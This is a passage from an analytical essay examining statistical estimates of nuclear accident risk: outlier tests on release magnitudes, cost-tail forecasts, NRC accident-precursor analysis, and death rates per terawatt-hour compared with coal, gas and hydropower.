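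If releases follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, as with costs. Wheatley and colleagues took the 15 events above magnitude 3.5 and compared two models. In the simpler one, all the magnitudes come from a single exponential distribution. In the other, an event comes from the exponential distribution with probability π, and otherwise from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

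f(x) = π α e^(−αx) + (1 − π) φ(x; μ, σ)

The best fit put 26% of the events, or about four of the 15, in a narrow bell curve around magnitude 7.7. Each of the four largest releases had at least a 94% probability of belonging to that curve, and the fifth-largest had almost no probability of belonging to it. A likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, gave p = 0.04. Wheatley and Sornette report 0.01 for the same 15 events and estimates.

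A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. In an exponential sample, the gap below the largest value, twice the gap below the second largest, three times the gap below the third, and so on, all have the same distribution. In Smythe's data, the gap below the fourth largest release is 2.1, so its weighted size is 8.4. The 15 weighted gaps add up to 25.1 (counting the distance from the smallest event to the threshold), which gives this one a share of 0.335. The chance that any of the 15 has a share this large is about

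15 × (1 − 0.335)¹⁴ ≈ 0.05

This allows for the fact that nobody predicted where the gap would be, but not for the choice of threshold. When Wheatley and Sornette used the 20 largest releases instead of 15, the p-value of their mixture test rose to 0.06. In their simulations with 15 events and no outliers, the same test gave false positives 16% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Smythe had already pointed out the gap in these data, so the test could hardly count as an independent check of his observation.

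Most of the study's other outlier tests found no significant outliers in the releases. This is weaker evidence against dragon kings than it seems, because those tests are bad at detecting clusters of outliers. In simulations with three outliers close together among 15 events, the mixture test detected them 93% of the time, while the other tests did so at most 43% of the time.

### Three Mile Island and Kyshtym

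The result depends on only four points, and one of them, Three Mile Island, looks wrong. Smythe gives it a release of 3.7 million terabecquerels, not far below Chernobyl's 5.2 million, but Lelieveld and colleagues put its release of iodine-131 at less than 0.7 terabecquerels. The accident released mainly xenon and similar gases, which the body hardly retains and which should count for very little on a scale of iodine equivalents. Three Mile Island Alert's *New publication about the Three Mile Island accident* (2020) reproduces an abstract that puts the xenon-133 at 22 million curies, or about 0.8 million terabecquerels. Smythe's figure also exceeds the reactor's whole stock of iodine-131, which the encyclopedia article *Three Mile Island accident* gives as 64 million curies, or 2.4 million terabecquerels. Counting only the iodine would give the accident a magnitude of about 1.

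The measured effects off site were also small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as quoted in Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident*, estimates that the two million people around the plant received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But the abstract from 2020 mentions chromosome tests on a small number of people that suggest doses hundreds of times higher than the physical measurements. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, argues that American officials and courts suppressed evidence of harm, though he also says that a large magnitude need not mean a large impact. Three Mile Island might belong in the cluster if the high doses were real and widespread, but tests on so few people are not enough to establish that.

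Without Three Mile Island, the chance of a gap this large rises from about 5% to 13%. Kyshtym is also doubtful as evidence about reactors, since it was an explosion of stored waste at a Soviet weapons complex. If we leave out both accidents, the chance is 28%. Only four of the 15 events happened at nuclear power plants (the fourth was at Paks in Hungary in 2003), too few to infer anything about the shape of a distribution.

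Smythe considered whether the gap might be an artefact. He calculated that closing it would require lowering the magnitudes of the next three largest accidents after Chernobyl by 1.0 to 1.6, which he thought highly unlikely. He may be right about Fukushima and Kyshtym. He also argued that nobody could have hidden an accident large enough to fall in the gap, which seems sound. Unrecorded small releases would only make the largest ones stand out more.

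Even if the gap is real, it need not come from a runaway process. A containment building keeps most of the radioactivity inside if it holds and may release a large part of it if it fails, so medium-sized releases might be rare. A reactor also can't release more than it contains. Chernobyl released about 1.8 million terabecquerels of iodine-131 by Lelieveld and colleagues' figures, roughly three quarters of what the core at Three Mile Island held. The largest releases may therefore cluster because they are close to a physical maximum. That maximum would help bound the release from a single reactor, but a site can have several reactors and a large stock of spent fuel.

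### Weaker evidence from the costs

The three suspected outliers among accident costs after 1980 are Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at the Monju reactor in Tsuruga, Japan, which the preprint puts at $15.5 billion. Wheatley and colleagues tested them against a Pareto distribution fitted to the other events, with thresholds from $20 million to $300 million. The p-values were mostly between 0.09 and 0.11. They regard the agreement across thresholds as evidence that the three are outliers, but every version of the test includes the same three accidents, so the results were bound to be similar. In their companion paper, Wheatley and Sornette found several tests significant at the 10% level when they used only the 8 to 19 costliest events.

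The result also depends on a cost estimate that later changed. With the preprint's costs and a threshold of $30 million, the test gives a p-value of about 0.10. Raising Chernobyl's cost from $32 billion to $259 billion, and changing nothing else, lowers the p-value to about 0.04.

The preprint notes that the three largest costs still lie roughly on a straight line in the log-log plot, so it models the dragon kings with a second, heavier Pareto tail (α = 0.4) above $1.1 billion. This estimate of α uses five events and has a standard error of 0.19, so it doesn't differ significantly from the 0.55 for the smaller events.

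### A 75-year return period and a 50% chance in 50 years

The forecasts in the preprint follow from three numbers: how often costly events happen, what share of them exceed $1.1 billion (five of the 59 since 1980), and how fast the tail falls beyond that. For a loss at least as large as Fukushima's $166 billion, the yearly rate is

0.003 × 388 × (5/59) × (166/1.1)^(−0.4) ≈ 0.013

which is once in 75 years. If such events happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in t years is e^(−t/75). This equals one half when t is 75 × ln 2, or about 52 years. "Once in 75 years" and "a 50% chance in the next 50 years" are therefore the same forecast, although the second sounds more alarming.

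Other assumptions give a longer wait. With 0.002 events per reactor-year and a single power law with α = 0.55, the return period is about 185 years, and the chance reaches 50% after 128 years. The published version gives 60 to 150 years for a 50% chance, a range that includes this figure. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, give 65 to 150 years, with a standard error of about 50%.

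Even these ranges are too narrow if the second tail is real. Its estimated α of 0.4 gives a return period of 75 years, but values within one standard error give anywhere from about 30 to almost 200 years. The loss that has a 1% chance in any year ranges from $54 billion to $332 billion across the models in the preprint.

The forecasts are also for costs rather than types of accident. The preprint gives a 50% chance of a "Chernobyl event", defined as a loss of at least $32 billion, within 27 years. If the threshold is raised to $259 billion, a later estimate of Chernobyl's cost, the same model gives a 50% chance within about 62 years, with no change in reactor safety.

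### The average loss depends on the assumed maximum

With α below 1, the average loss is finite only if losses have a maximum. For a Pareto distribution that starts at u and stops at m, the average is

α/(1 − α) × (m^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − m^(−α))

When m is much larger than u, this is close to α/(1 − α) × u^α × m^(1−α). Multiplying the maximum by ten therefore multiplies the average by 10^(1−α), which is about 2.8 for α = 0.55. The table gives the average loss per event above $20 million:

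| Largest possible loss | One power law, α = 0.55 | Heavier tail above $1.1 billion, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $166 billion (Fukushima) | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1.7 trillion | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $17 trillion | $11 billion | $20 billion |

The preprint has the same figures but seems to have swapped the two models' labels. Its text reports averages that rise from $1.5 billion to $5.5 billion, a factor of about 3.5, and both come from the heavier tail. Since about one such event happens a year, these are also roughly the whole industry's average yearly losses.

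Wheatley and colleagues compare the $1.5 billion a year with the construction cost of a large plant. But the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $8 billion, so even an average over 50 years would have a standard error of more than $1 billion. The $1.5 billion figure also rests on the assumption that no accident can be worse than Fukushima. Yet in the preprint they mention that an accident could make New York or Zurich uninhabitable, at a cost of tens of trillions of dollars. They find no sign of a maximum in the data, but a record with two or three very large accidents could hardly show one.

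### What the smaller costs consist of

Cost is a poor measure of how dangerous an event was. In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues find that cost rises by a factor of only about 2.7 with each INES level, although each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. At that rate, a level 7 accident should cost about $4.5 billion, and Fukushima's cost would correspond to level 10.6. They attribute the mismatch to the scale, which does have serious faults, but much of it arises because an event can be very expensive without bringing a reactor close to an accident.

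The ETH group's later work makes this clear. In 2018, Wheatley and colleagues presented a new database of about 900 events, which they call "considerably larger and of much higher quality" than the earlier one. An expert in nuclear technology reviewed the events, and more than 90% have official sources. The costs of the three best-known accidents changed again:

| | 2015 preprint | Published version | 2018 database |
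|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |
| Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | $110–225 billion |

*(The first two columns are in 2013 dollars and the third in 2017 dollars.)*

The cost estimate for Three Mile Island rose at least 39-fold because the new database includes safety improvements at other plants. But the estimate for the 1982 accident at Chernobyl's unit 1 fell from $1.1 billion to between $10 million and $100 million. Monju, the third suspected outlier, is not among the six power-plant events above $5 billion, and all 83 events at other civilian facilities together cost only $4 billion to $8 billion. So either the new estimate for Monju is far lower than in the earlier lists, or the group left it out.

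The three accidents account for about 80% of the total cost, but that share depends on what counts as an accident. The database excludes Sellafield, where cleanup and decommissioning may cost $170 billion, about two thirds of it for civilian work.

Many of the other expensive events were minor in terms of safety. The 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, rated INES level 0, cost $10 billion to $13.5 billion in lost output alone. Both reactors at the Cook plant in Michigan stood idle for three years from 1997 because of doubts about the containment design, a level 1 event that cost $3.6 billion to $5 billion. Management weaknesses at Browns Ferry and Sequoyah in the 1980s cost about $9 billion to $10 billion in downtime and repairs.

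The breakdown by type of cost is the strongest reason to doubt that small losses can be used to estimate the tail of large ones. The three big accidents caused $200 billion to $350 billion of economic damage to the public. The other 784 power-plant events together caused almost none, and less than $1 billion of harm to life and health. Their combined cost of $153 billion to $280 billion consists of downtime, retrofits and damage on site. A slope fitted to these costs describes how repair and outage costs vary, but gives very little information about how far radioactive material might spread or how many people would have to move.

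The 2018 counts have the shape that the dragon-king hypothesis predicts. Forty power-plant events cost more than $1 billion, six more than $5 billion and three more than $100 billion. Between $1 billion and $5 billion, the tail falls with an α of about 1.2. If it continued at that rate, we would expect about 0.16 events above $100 billion. This is suggestive, but only six events lie above $5 billion, and Three Mile Island drops out of the top three if we exclude the retrofits. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) also reports a separate regime for the largest events, in the severity of near misses.

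The tail is harder to bound if the largest accidents are dragon kings, produced by a separate mechanism, because only those two or three accidents are direct evidence about that mechanism. Even if no such mechanism exists, the slope is fitted to a mix of repair bills and the costs of evacuating towns.

Wheatley and colleagues have stopped relying on the slope. In their 2018 paper on near misses, they assume that a core damage accident costs society about $100 billion on average, and multiply this by a separately estimated frequency. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected loss is $10 million per reactor-year. The averages in the preprint, divided among 388 reactors, range from about $4 million to $53 million depending on the assumed maximum. The newer method makes it easier to see where the severity estimate comes from, but the $100 billion is a rough figure based mainly on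 three accidents, one of which did almost no damage outside the plant.

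## Near misses as data

Core melts are so rare that Wheatley and colleagues estimate their frequency from precursors, which are events that did not damage the core but would have if more things had failed. The importance of a precursor depends on how close it came to a melt, not on its cost, which may be very low.

### Adding up probabilities

For each precursor, an analyst estimates the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. This is the event's conditional core damage probability, p. The sum of these probabilities approximates the expected number of melts, and dividing it by the reactor-years T in which the events happened gives the melt rate:

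rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Suppose, in an invented example, that a fleet has three precursors in 1,000 reactor-years:

| Event | Conditional probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| An emergency pump is out of service for months | 0.001 |
| Outside power fails while a diesel generator is broken | 0.009 |
| A relief valve sticks open and operators cut back the cooling | 0.09 |
| Sum | 0.1 |

The estimated rate is 0.1 melts per 1,000 reactor-years, or 1 per 10,000, even though no reactor in the fleet has melted.

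Now suppose that the stuck valve did lead to a melt. It is tempting to count the event as 1, which raises the sum to 1.01 and the rate to about 10 per 10,000. On average, this rule counts too much. Nine times in a hundred, such an event ends in a melt and adds 1 to the sum, and the other 91 times it adds 0.09. Its average contribution is

0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.09 ≈ 0.17

which is nearly twice the correct 0.09. (For any p, the result is 2p − p².) An analyst can count only melts, or can count every event at its conditional probability, but mixing the two counts much of the risk twice. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve at Three Mile Island could have closed, yet the NRC gives that accident a probability of 1.

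Near misses make the estimate far more precise if their conditional probabilities of core damage are right. A fleet with 100 near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, will probably have had no core damage. In that case, the rule of three gives only a 95% upper bound of 30 per 10,000 reactor-years. The near misses give an estimate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a standard error of 10%.

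To find p, analysts take a probabilistic risk assessment, assign a probability of 1 to each failure that occurred, and recalculate. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) presents simplified models for this purpose. Its model of a pressurized-water reactor has 77 fault trees, compared with 4,260 in the assessment of the Swiss plant at Leibstadt. In one example, a boiling-water reactor loses outside power and one of its two diesel generators fails, which gives a 1.3 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

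In another example, one of three pumps that supply backup water to the steam generators is out of service for a month, but no accident begins in that time. The calculated melt frequency rises from 3.9 to 7.4 per 100,000 reactor-years. Over one month, this raises the chance of a melt from 3.2 to 6.1 in a million, and only the difference of 2.9 in a million counts towards the sum.

### The American programme since 1979

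In 1978 the Lewis group recommended that the NRC analyse precursors as they occurred. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). American plants must report failures of safety functions, so the analysts could start with about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They chose 529 for detailed review (NRC meeting minutes, 1983) and identified 169 precursors.

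They estimated a melt rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. An NRC summary of the first report gives a range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 and names three major events: Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California. The Rancho Seco event happened in 1978, when a worker changing a light bulb on the control panel dropped the bulb and caused a short circuit.

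Almost any fault could count as a precursor if one imagined enough further failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the example of a burned-out bulb in an office, which would qualify if the NRC paired every fault with a rupture of the reactor vessel. The NRC therefore screens out minor events and generally requires a probability of at least 1 in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines an "important" precursor as one with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" precursor as one with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

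For 1980 and 1981, the estimated melt rate fell to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Much of this drop may reflect a single accident, Three Mile Island. If counted as one melt in 400 to 500 reactor-years, it alone contributes 2.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and models changed so often. The early analysts used one generic set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types. Models built for the programme, with fault trees for individual plants, were first used for the 1994 events. But the drop in serious events is probably too large for changes in method to explain fully. Sattison's tables list 88 precursors with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 from 1984 to 1993, while Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024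 Annual Report*, counts two from 2015 to 2024.

The decline was not smooth. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* lists seven important precursors in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, after only one from 2003 to 2009. In August 2011, for example, an earthquake cut outside power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia while a backup feedwater pump was out of service for testing, and a diesel generator then failed. The probabilities that these seven events would lead to a melt add up to 0.0027 over about 312 reactor-years, or 0.09 melts per 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC found a statistically significant upward trend in these events, but the later count shows that it did not last.

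In 2024, the NRC's analysts screened 165 event reports, examined 24 events and identified nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme. Both important precursors in that decade began with a loss of outside power and together account for about 65% of the summed risk. If they contribute equally, the sum's standard error from chance alone is almost half its value. Hunter also reports 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, which matches the record set in 1990 to 1992.

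More recent results are similar. The NRC (2026) reported no abnormal occurrences, a category that includes significant precursors, at commercial plants in fiscal 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) lists five reactors that need additional inspection and none in the more serious categories. One of the five is Hope Creek in New Jersey, whose owner did not properly address water getting into a diesel generator's lubricating oil.

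### The corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, found a hole in the steel beside one of them. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about 1 cm thick had been holding back the water, at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

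Warning signs had been present since 1999, when rust and boric acid began clogging air filters inside the containment building. In late 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of December, because similar plants had cracked nozzles. After the owner objected, the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February.

If the lining had burst, water would have escaped and the emergency pumps would have started. The plant was designed for this kind of leak, but debris could have blocked the sump that the pumps would later have needed to draw water from. The NRC's analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000 over a year. In 2013, the NRC still listed this case as the most recent significant precursor.

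A precursor enters the record only when someone finds it, and this hole had been growing for years while the plant appeared to be running normally. Sums for recent years may therefore be too low, and analysts have to revise them when a long-standing fault is found. Finding the fault also changes the risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* describes a 2003 industry programme to address this type of damage, which should have made a repetition less likely.

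### A hundredfold fall and a regional comparison

Wheatley and colleagues estimate from the American precursors that the melt rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute this to retrofits and to lessons from the accident. They conclude that the recent record supports the figures in American risk assessments, which are below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps as low as 0.1 per 10,000 for plants with good safety systems and few external hazards.

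Their comparison of regions divides each estimate into near misses and the contribution of the major accidents:

| Region | Reactor-years | Near misses, per 10,000 reactor-years (10%–90% range) | Major accidents, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 2.5 (1.4–3.6) | 2.3 |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | none |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | none |
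| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 (0.7–2.1) | 12.1 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.8 (3.0–6.1) | 4.3 |

*(The 12.1 includes near misses at Fukushima Daini as well as the three melts at Fukushima Daiichi.)*

The American rows imply about 10 expected melts per 10,000 reactor-years before 1980, even excluding Three Mile Island. The average since then is 17 times lower. The fall is hundredfold only between the 1970s and recent years, because the average since 1980 includes the worse years of the 1980s.

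The table also allows a rough test of the method. Multiplying the near-miss rates by the reactor-years and adding Fukushima Daini gives about 3.6 expected melts worldwide. Five occurred, in three accidents, and chance could easily explain the difference. For the United States, where the NRC analysed the events individually, the near misses add up to 1.1 expected melts, and one occurred. These results are encouraging, but so few melts might not be enough to detect an error of a factor of two or three in the near-miss estimates.

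Wheatley and colleagues calculate an expected loss of $10 million per reactor-year, which comes to about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour for a reactor that produces 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. They assume one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, which they consider conservative for present-generation Western reactors. They describe this cost as similar to the external costs of renewables and several times smaller than those of fossil fuels. At the world's historical rate of 2.4 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, the cost would be 0.24 cents per kilowatt-hour.

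Near misses provide evidence only for the accident frequency in this calculation. If the average accident cost $1 trillion instead of the assumed $100 billion, the result would be ten times as high, and we could not use data on American diesel failures, however extensive, to check either figure.

### How much of the risk comes from outside

The group at ETH Zurich later collected more events. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* (Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,250 events that were significant for safety. About 52% began outside the nuclear island, the part of a plant that houses the reactor and its main cooling systems. The events most often affected emergency power and emergency core cooling. Human and organizational factors contributed about as much as technical ones.

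Sornette and Ayoub then combined the database with the simplified risk models. They attribute 95% of the risk to "exogenous factors", or external causes. They calculate that designing new reactors to withstand these could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years of worldwide operation. With 415 reactors, that is about one per 125,000 reactor-years, close to the core damage target that many countries set for new plants.

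The 95% figure should be treated with caution. Natural phenomena caused only five of the 74 American precursors from 2015 to 2024. Both figures could be right if a few external events account for most of the risk. But in the 2018 regional table, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which both began inside the plant, make up almost a quarter of the summed risk, while Fukushima Daiichi and Daini make up about 40%. The share attributed to external causes therefore depends heavily on how the analyst weights a handful of accidents.

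### Forerunners of the three major accidents

Wheatley and colleagues argue that a similar but less severe event came before every major accident. This is part of their case for pooling data from different reactors.

In November 1975, operators at Leningrad were restarting an RBMK reactor, the type that later exploded at Chernobyl. Xenon had built up and the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods, as also happened at Chernobyl. Power surged in one part of the core and a fuel channel burst. Soviet specialists investigated and recommended changes, but the authorities kept the accident secret, and the operators at Chernobyl did not learn its causes.

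The September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, in which a relief valve stuck open, resembled Three Mile Island even more closely. The operators misread the same kind of gauge and cut off the emergency cooling. But the reactor was at only 9% power, and they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer of both reactors, warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. Thirteen months later, when Three Mile Island melted down, the company had still not passed the warning on to its customers.

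On 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Blayais plant in southwestern France. The flood disabled safety pumps at two reactors, and the storm cut some power lines. Enough pumps and power remained to cool the reactors, and the event has an INES rating of only 2. The owner, EDF, had planned to raise the dikes but had postponed the work. The flood led France to review the protection of all its nuclear plants.

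Specialists recognized the danger in all three cases before the later accident. The warnings from Leningrad and Davis-Besse did not reach the operators of the reactors where those accidents happened. Learning from Blayais also required someone in Japan to see that a tsunami could disable the same equipment as a storm surge in France.

But precursors are much easier to pick out once the accident has happened. American plants submitted an average of about 1,800 event reports a year from 1969 to 1979, and nobody ranked them systematically until after Three Mile Island. Even a good ranking leaves many candidates, and none of the 88 serious precursors from 1984 to 1993 was followed by a core melt at an American plant. Ranking can still help a regulator decide what to fix first, and an early NRC review of the programme found its methods reasonable for that purpose.

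The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also flooded the Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 km to the south, and nearly caused a disaster there. Three of Daini's four reactors lost the seawater pumps that removed their heat. One of the plant's four outside power lines survived, so the operators could still read their instruments and control the plant. Workers laid about 9 km of heavy cable by hand to power replacement pump motors, and all four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

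The regional table implies that Wheatley and colleagues gave each of Daini's four reactors about a 10% chance of core damage. It is hard to say whether that figure is right. The reactors shared one surviving power line, so their outcomes were far from independent. This makes four meltdowns at once much more likely than if each reactor had an independent 10% chance, though the expected number of meltdowns is the same.

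### Borrowed probabilities

A precursor estimate depends partly on probabilistic risk assessment. The record shows how often things start to go wrong, but the probability of the remaining steps comes from the same kind of event trees and fault trees that risk assessments use. If those trees understate that probability by a factor of ten, the precursor estimate will be ten times too low as well. Recent precursor estimates therefore agree with the plants' own figures partly because both rely on the same kind of model. The NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* describes the programme only as a "partial check" on the scenarios in risk assessments.

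Near misses reveal scenarios that the models lack. According to a 2010 NRC report cited by Wheatley and colleagues, the commission's models did not capture 30% of the more than negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010. If the missing events were as serious on average as the others, adding them would raise the total risk by 43%, less than the doubling that the Lewis group considered important. But two events can account for most of a decade's risk, so the missing 30% may represent a much smaller or larger share of it.

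Outside the United States, the probabilities are cruder. Wheatley and colleagues converted INES levels into conditional probabilities and call the results very imprecise. Northern and western Europe and Canada had only seven events at level 3 or above. If each counts for about as much as a reactor at Daini, those seven are enough to produce the region's entire estimate, which is then little more than seven INES ratings multiplied by an assumed number. INES also rates no near miss above level 3, which makes the conversion less reliable.

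Hazards that have not yet struck are a more serious gap. Ayoub and colleagues represent an earthquake or flood by the damage it caused inside the plant. A wave that stops just short of the pumps causes no damage, so it adds nothing to the sum, even if a slightly higher wave would have melted three reactors. Before March 2011, a precursor count for Fukushima Daiichi would have contained no sign of the tsunami risk.

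The recent American figures may have the same problem. If neither of the two important precursors from 2015 to 2024 reached 1 in 1,000, all 74 precursors add up to less than 0.0031 expected melts. Over roughly 950 reactor-years, that is at most 0.03 melts per 10,000 reactor-years, about a tenth of what the simplified ETH models calculate for a typical plant. Part of the difference probably comes from rare initiating events, such as the rupture of a large pipe or a very strong earthquake. The precursor count leaves these out because none happened in those ten years, whereas a risk assessment would at least include them.

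The method also stops at core damage. The NRC screens out events that would matter only after a melt, such as a fault in the containment building alone. Ayoub and colleagues assume that one melt in ten causes a large release, unless the containment had already failed. Wheatley and colleagues suggest extending precursor analysis to releases, because Three Mile Island could have been much worse. Until someone does, near misses can improve estimates of how often reactors melt, but they provide almost no information about how much radioactivity a melt would release.

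## Deaths per unit of electricity

Core damage harms people only if radioactive material escapes or people have to flee, so defenders of nuclear power often count deaths instead. Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, call nuclear power's track record remarkably safe compared with that of coal and gas. The best-known figures, from Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* at Our World in Data, are 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) for nuclear power and 24.6 for coal. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

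### The deaths behind the figure

Ritchie divides the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima by all the nuclear electricity generated from 1965 to 2021:

(433 + 2,314) / 96,876 TWh ≈ 0.028 deaths per TWh

Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* explains both death tolls. At Chernobyl, 30 workers and firefighters died in the explosion or within weeks. Another 19 who had survived acute radiation sickness died by 2006, mostly from unrelated causes, but the article includes them as a precaution.

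The remaining 384 are estimated deaths from thyroid cancer among people who were under 18 at the time, many of whom drank milk containing radioactive iodine. Doctors had diagnosed 19,233 such cancers by 2015, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation attributed about a quarter of them to the accident. Ritchie assumes that 2% to 8% of the patients in that quarter will die of the disease and uses the upper figure.

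Only one of the 2,314 Fukushima deaths was from radiation, that of a worker who had lung cancer. The Japanese government attributes the others to the stress and disruption of the evacuation, in which more than 160,000 people left their homes. These evacuation deaths make up 84% of the total for nuclear power. They are hard to separate from the effects of the tsunami, and a smaller evacuation might have caused fewer.

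### Why estimates for Chernobyl differ a hundredfold

Boing Boing's *Nuclear energy is the safest major energy source* (2017) quotes Our World in Data, which that year still put Chernobyl's death toll in the tens of thousands. In 2005, the World Health Organization estimated up to 4,000 deaths, but only for the most contaminated areas. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss research centre, estimates 9,000 for Ukraine, Russia and Belarus and 33,000 for the whole northern hemisphere over 70 years. Other estimates from the early 2000s range from 16,000 to 60,000.

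Most of the difference comes from how the estimates treat very small doses. The linear no-threshold model assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Suppose the risk of a fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The model then predicts 500 deaths if a million people each receive 0.01 sieverts, and also if 100 million people each receive 0.0001 sieverts, about two weeks of natural background radiation. But if doses below 0.02 sieverts are harmless, neither exposure would cause any deaths.

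Health statistics can't settle the matter, because nobody could detect 500 extra deaths among 100 million people, some 20 million of whom would die of cancer anyway. Ritchie points out that cancer rates in Ukraine are not higher closer to the plant, and takes this as a sign of a threshold, but this is weak evidence because such a small increase would be undetectable even if it were real.

The evidence for the linear model at these doses is also indirect. The standard risk estimates come mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses in less than a second. Applying these estimates to small doses spread over years introduces large uncertainties. Ian Fairlie, who co-wrote one of the higher estimates for Chernobyl, makes this argument in nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026).

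The table shows how the choice affects the figure for nuclear power if everything else stays the same:

| Deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 33,000 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 |

Even the highest value is less than a quarter of Ritchie's figure for gas (2.8). However, she puts wind at 0.04 and solar at 0.02, so any of the larger estimates would move nuclear power from their level to well above it. Ritchie warns against reading much into the differences between the three.

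### Why the average of a record is usually too low

Suppose an industry has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and is otherwise harmless. Its expected death toll is 100 people a year. But a 50-year record has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no accident, and therefore no deaths. It has a 31% chance of containing exactly one accident, which gives an average of 200 deaths a year, and a 9% chance of containing two or more, which gives at least 400.

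These averages are correct when taken over all possible records, but a single record is more likely to give an average that is too low than one that is too high. When the average is too high, it can be far too high. A record without accidents also doesn't show how much to correct the average. By the rule of three, 50 years without an accident are compatible with a yearly chance of an accident of up to about 6%, or 600 deaths a year.

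The nuclear record does contain deadly accidents, but the same problem arises if their death tolls have a heavy tail. Suppose accidents killing at least 400 people happen at the historical rate of two in 20,551 reactor-years, or once in 25 years for today's fleet. Suppose also that their death tolls follow a power law with a tail index of 0.7, the value several studies found for accident costs, up to a maximum of one million deaths. The average accident would then kill about 8,900 people, but two accidents would average less than that about 85% of the time, so the average of 1,374 for Ritchie's two death tolls would not be surprising.

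The world's reactors generate roughly 2,700 TWh a year, so this model implies 0.13 deaths per TWh. That is almost five times Ritchie's figure for nuclear, but less than a hundredth of her figure for coal. The result depends on an arbitrary maximum death toll and on a tail index estimated from repair bills and lost output rather than from deaths. Raising the maximum to 100 million deaths gives about 0.6 deaths per TWh.

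### The Banqiao dam failure

A single disaster can account for most of an energy source's average death rate, as it does for hydropower. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam in China's Henan province failed, along with others nearby. Ritchie counts about 176,000 deaths from hydropower accidents between 1965 and 2021, 171,000 of them from Banqiao. Hydropower's rate is 1.3 deaths per TWh with the disaster included and 0.04 without it.

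The study that supplied Ritchie's accident list had calculated hydropower's death rate only for 1990 to 2013. She extended the period to include some very large earlier accidents. Without them, hydropower would have looked about as safe as wind.

The toll is also disputed. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials* describes the 171,000 as direct and indirect deaths. *What About Chernobyl?*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group Generation Atomic, says that about 100,000 people drowned and at least as many died in the epidemics and famine that followed. PSI counts 26,000 deaths for Banqiao and the nearby Shimantan dam, which would lower the rate for hydropower to 0.22.

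Whether to include Banqiao depends on the purpose, as with Chernobyl in the count of core melts. Banqiao belongs in an average for the world's dams since 1965. Someone assessing a dam in Norway could argue for leaving it out, but would then have very few accidents to use in estimating how bad a failure could be.

### The Paul Scherrer Institute's comparison

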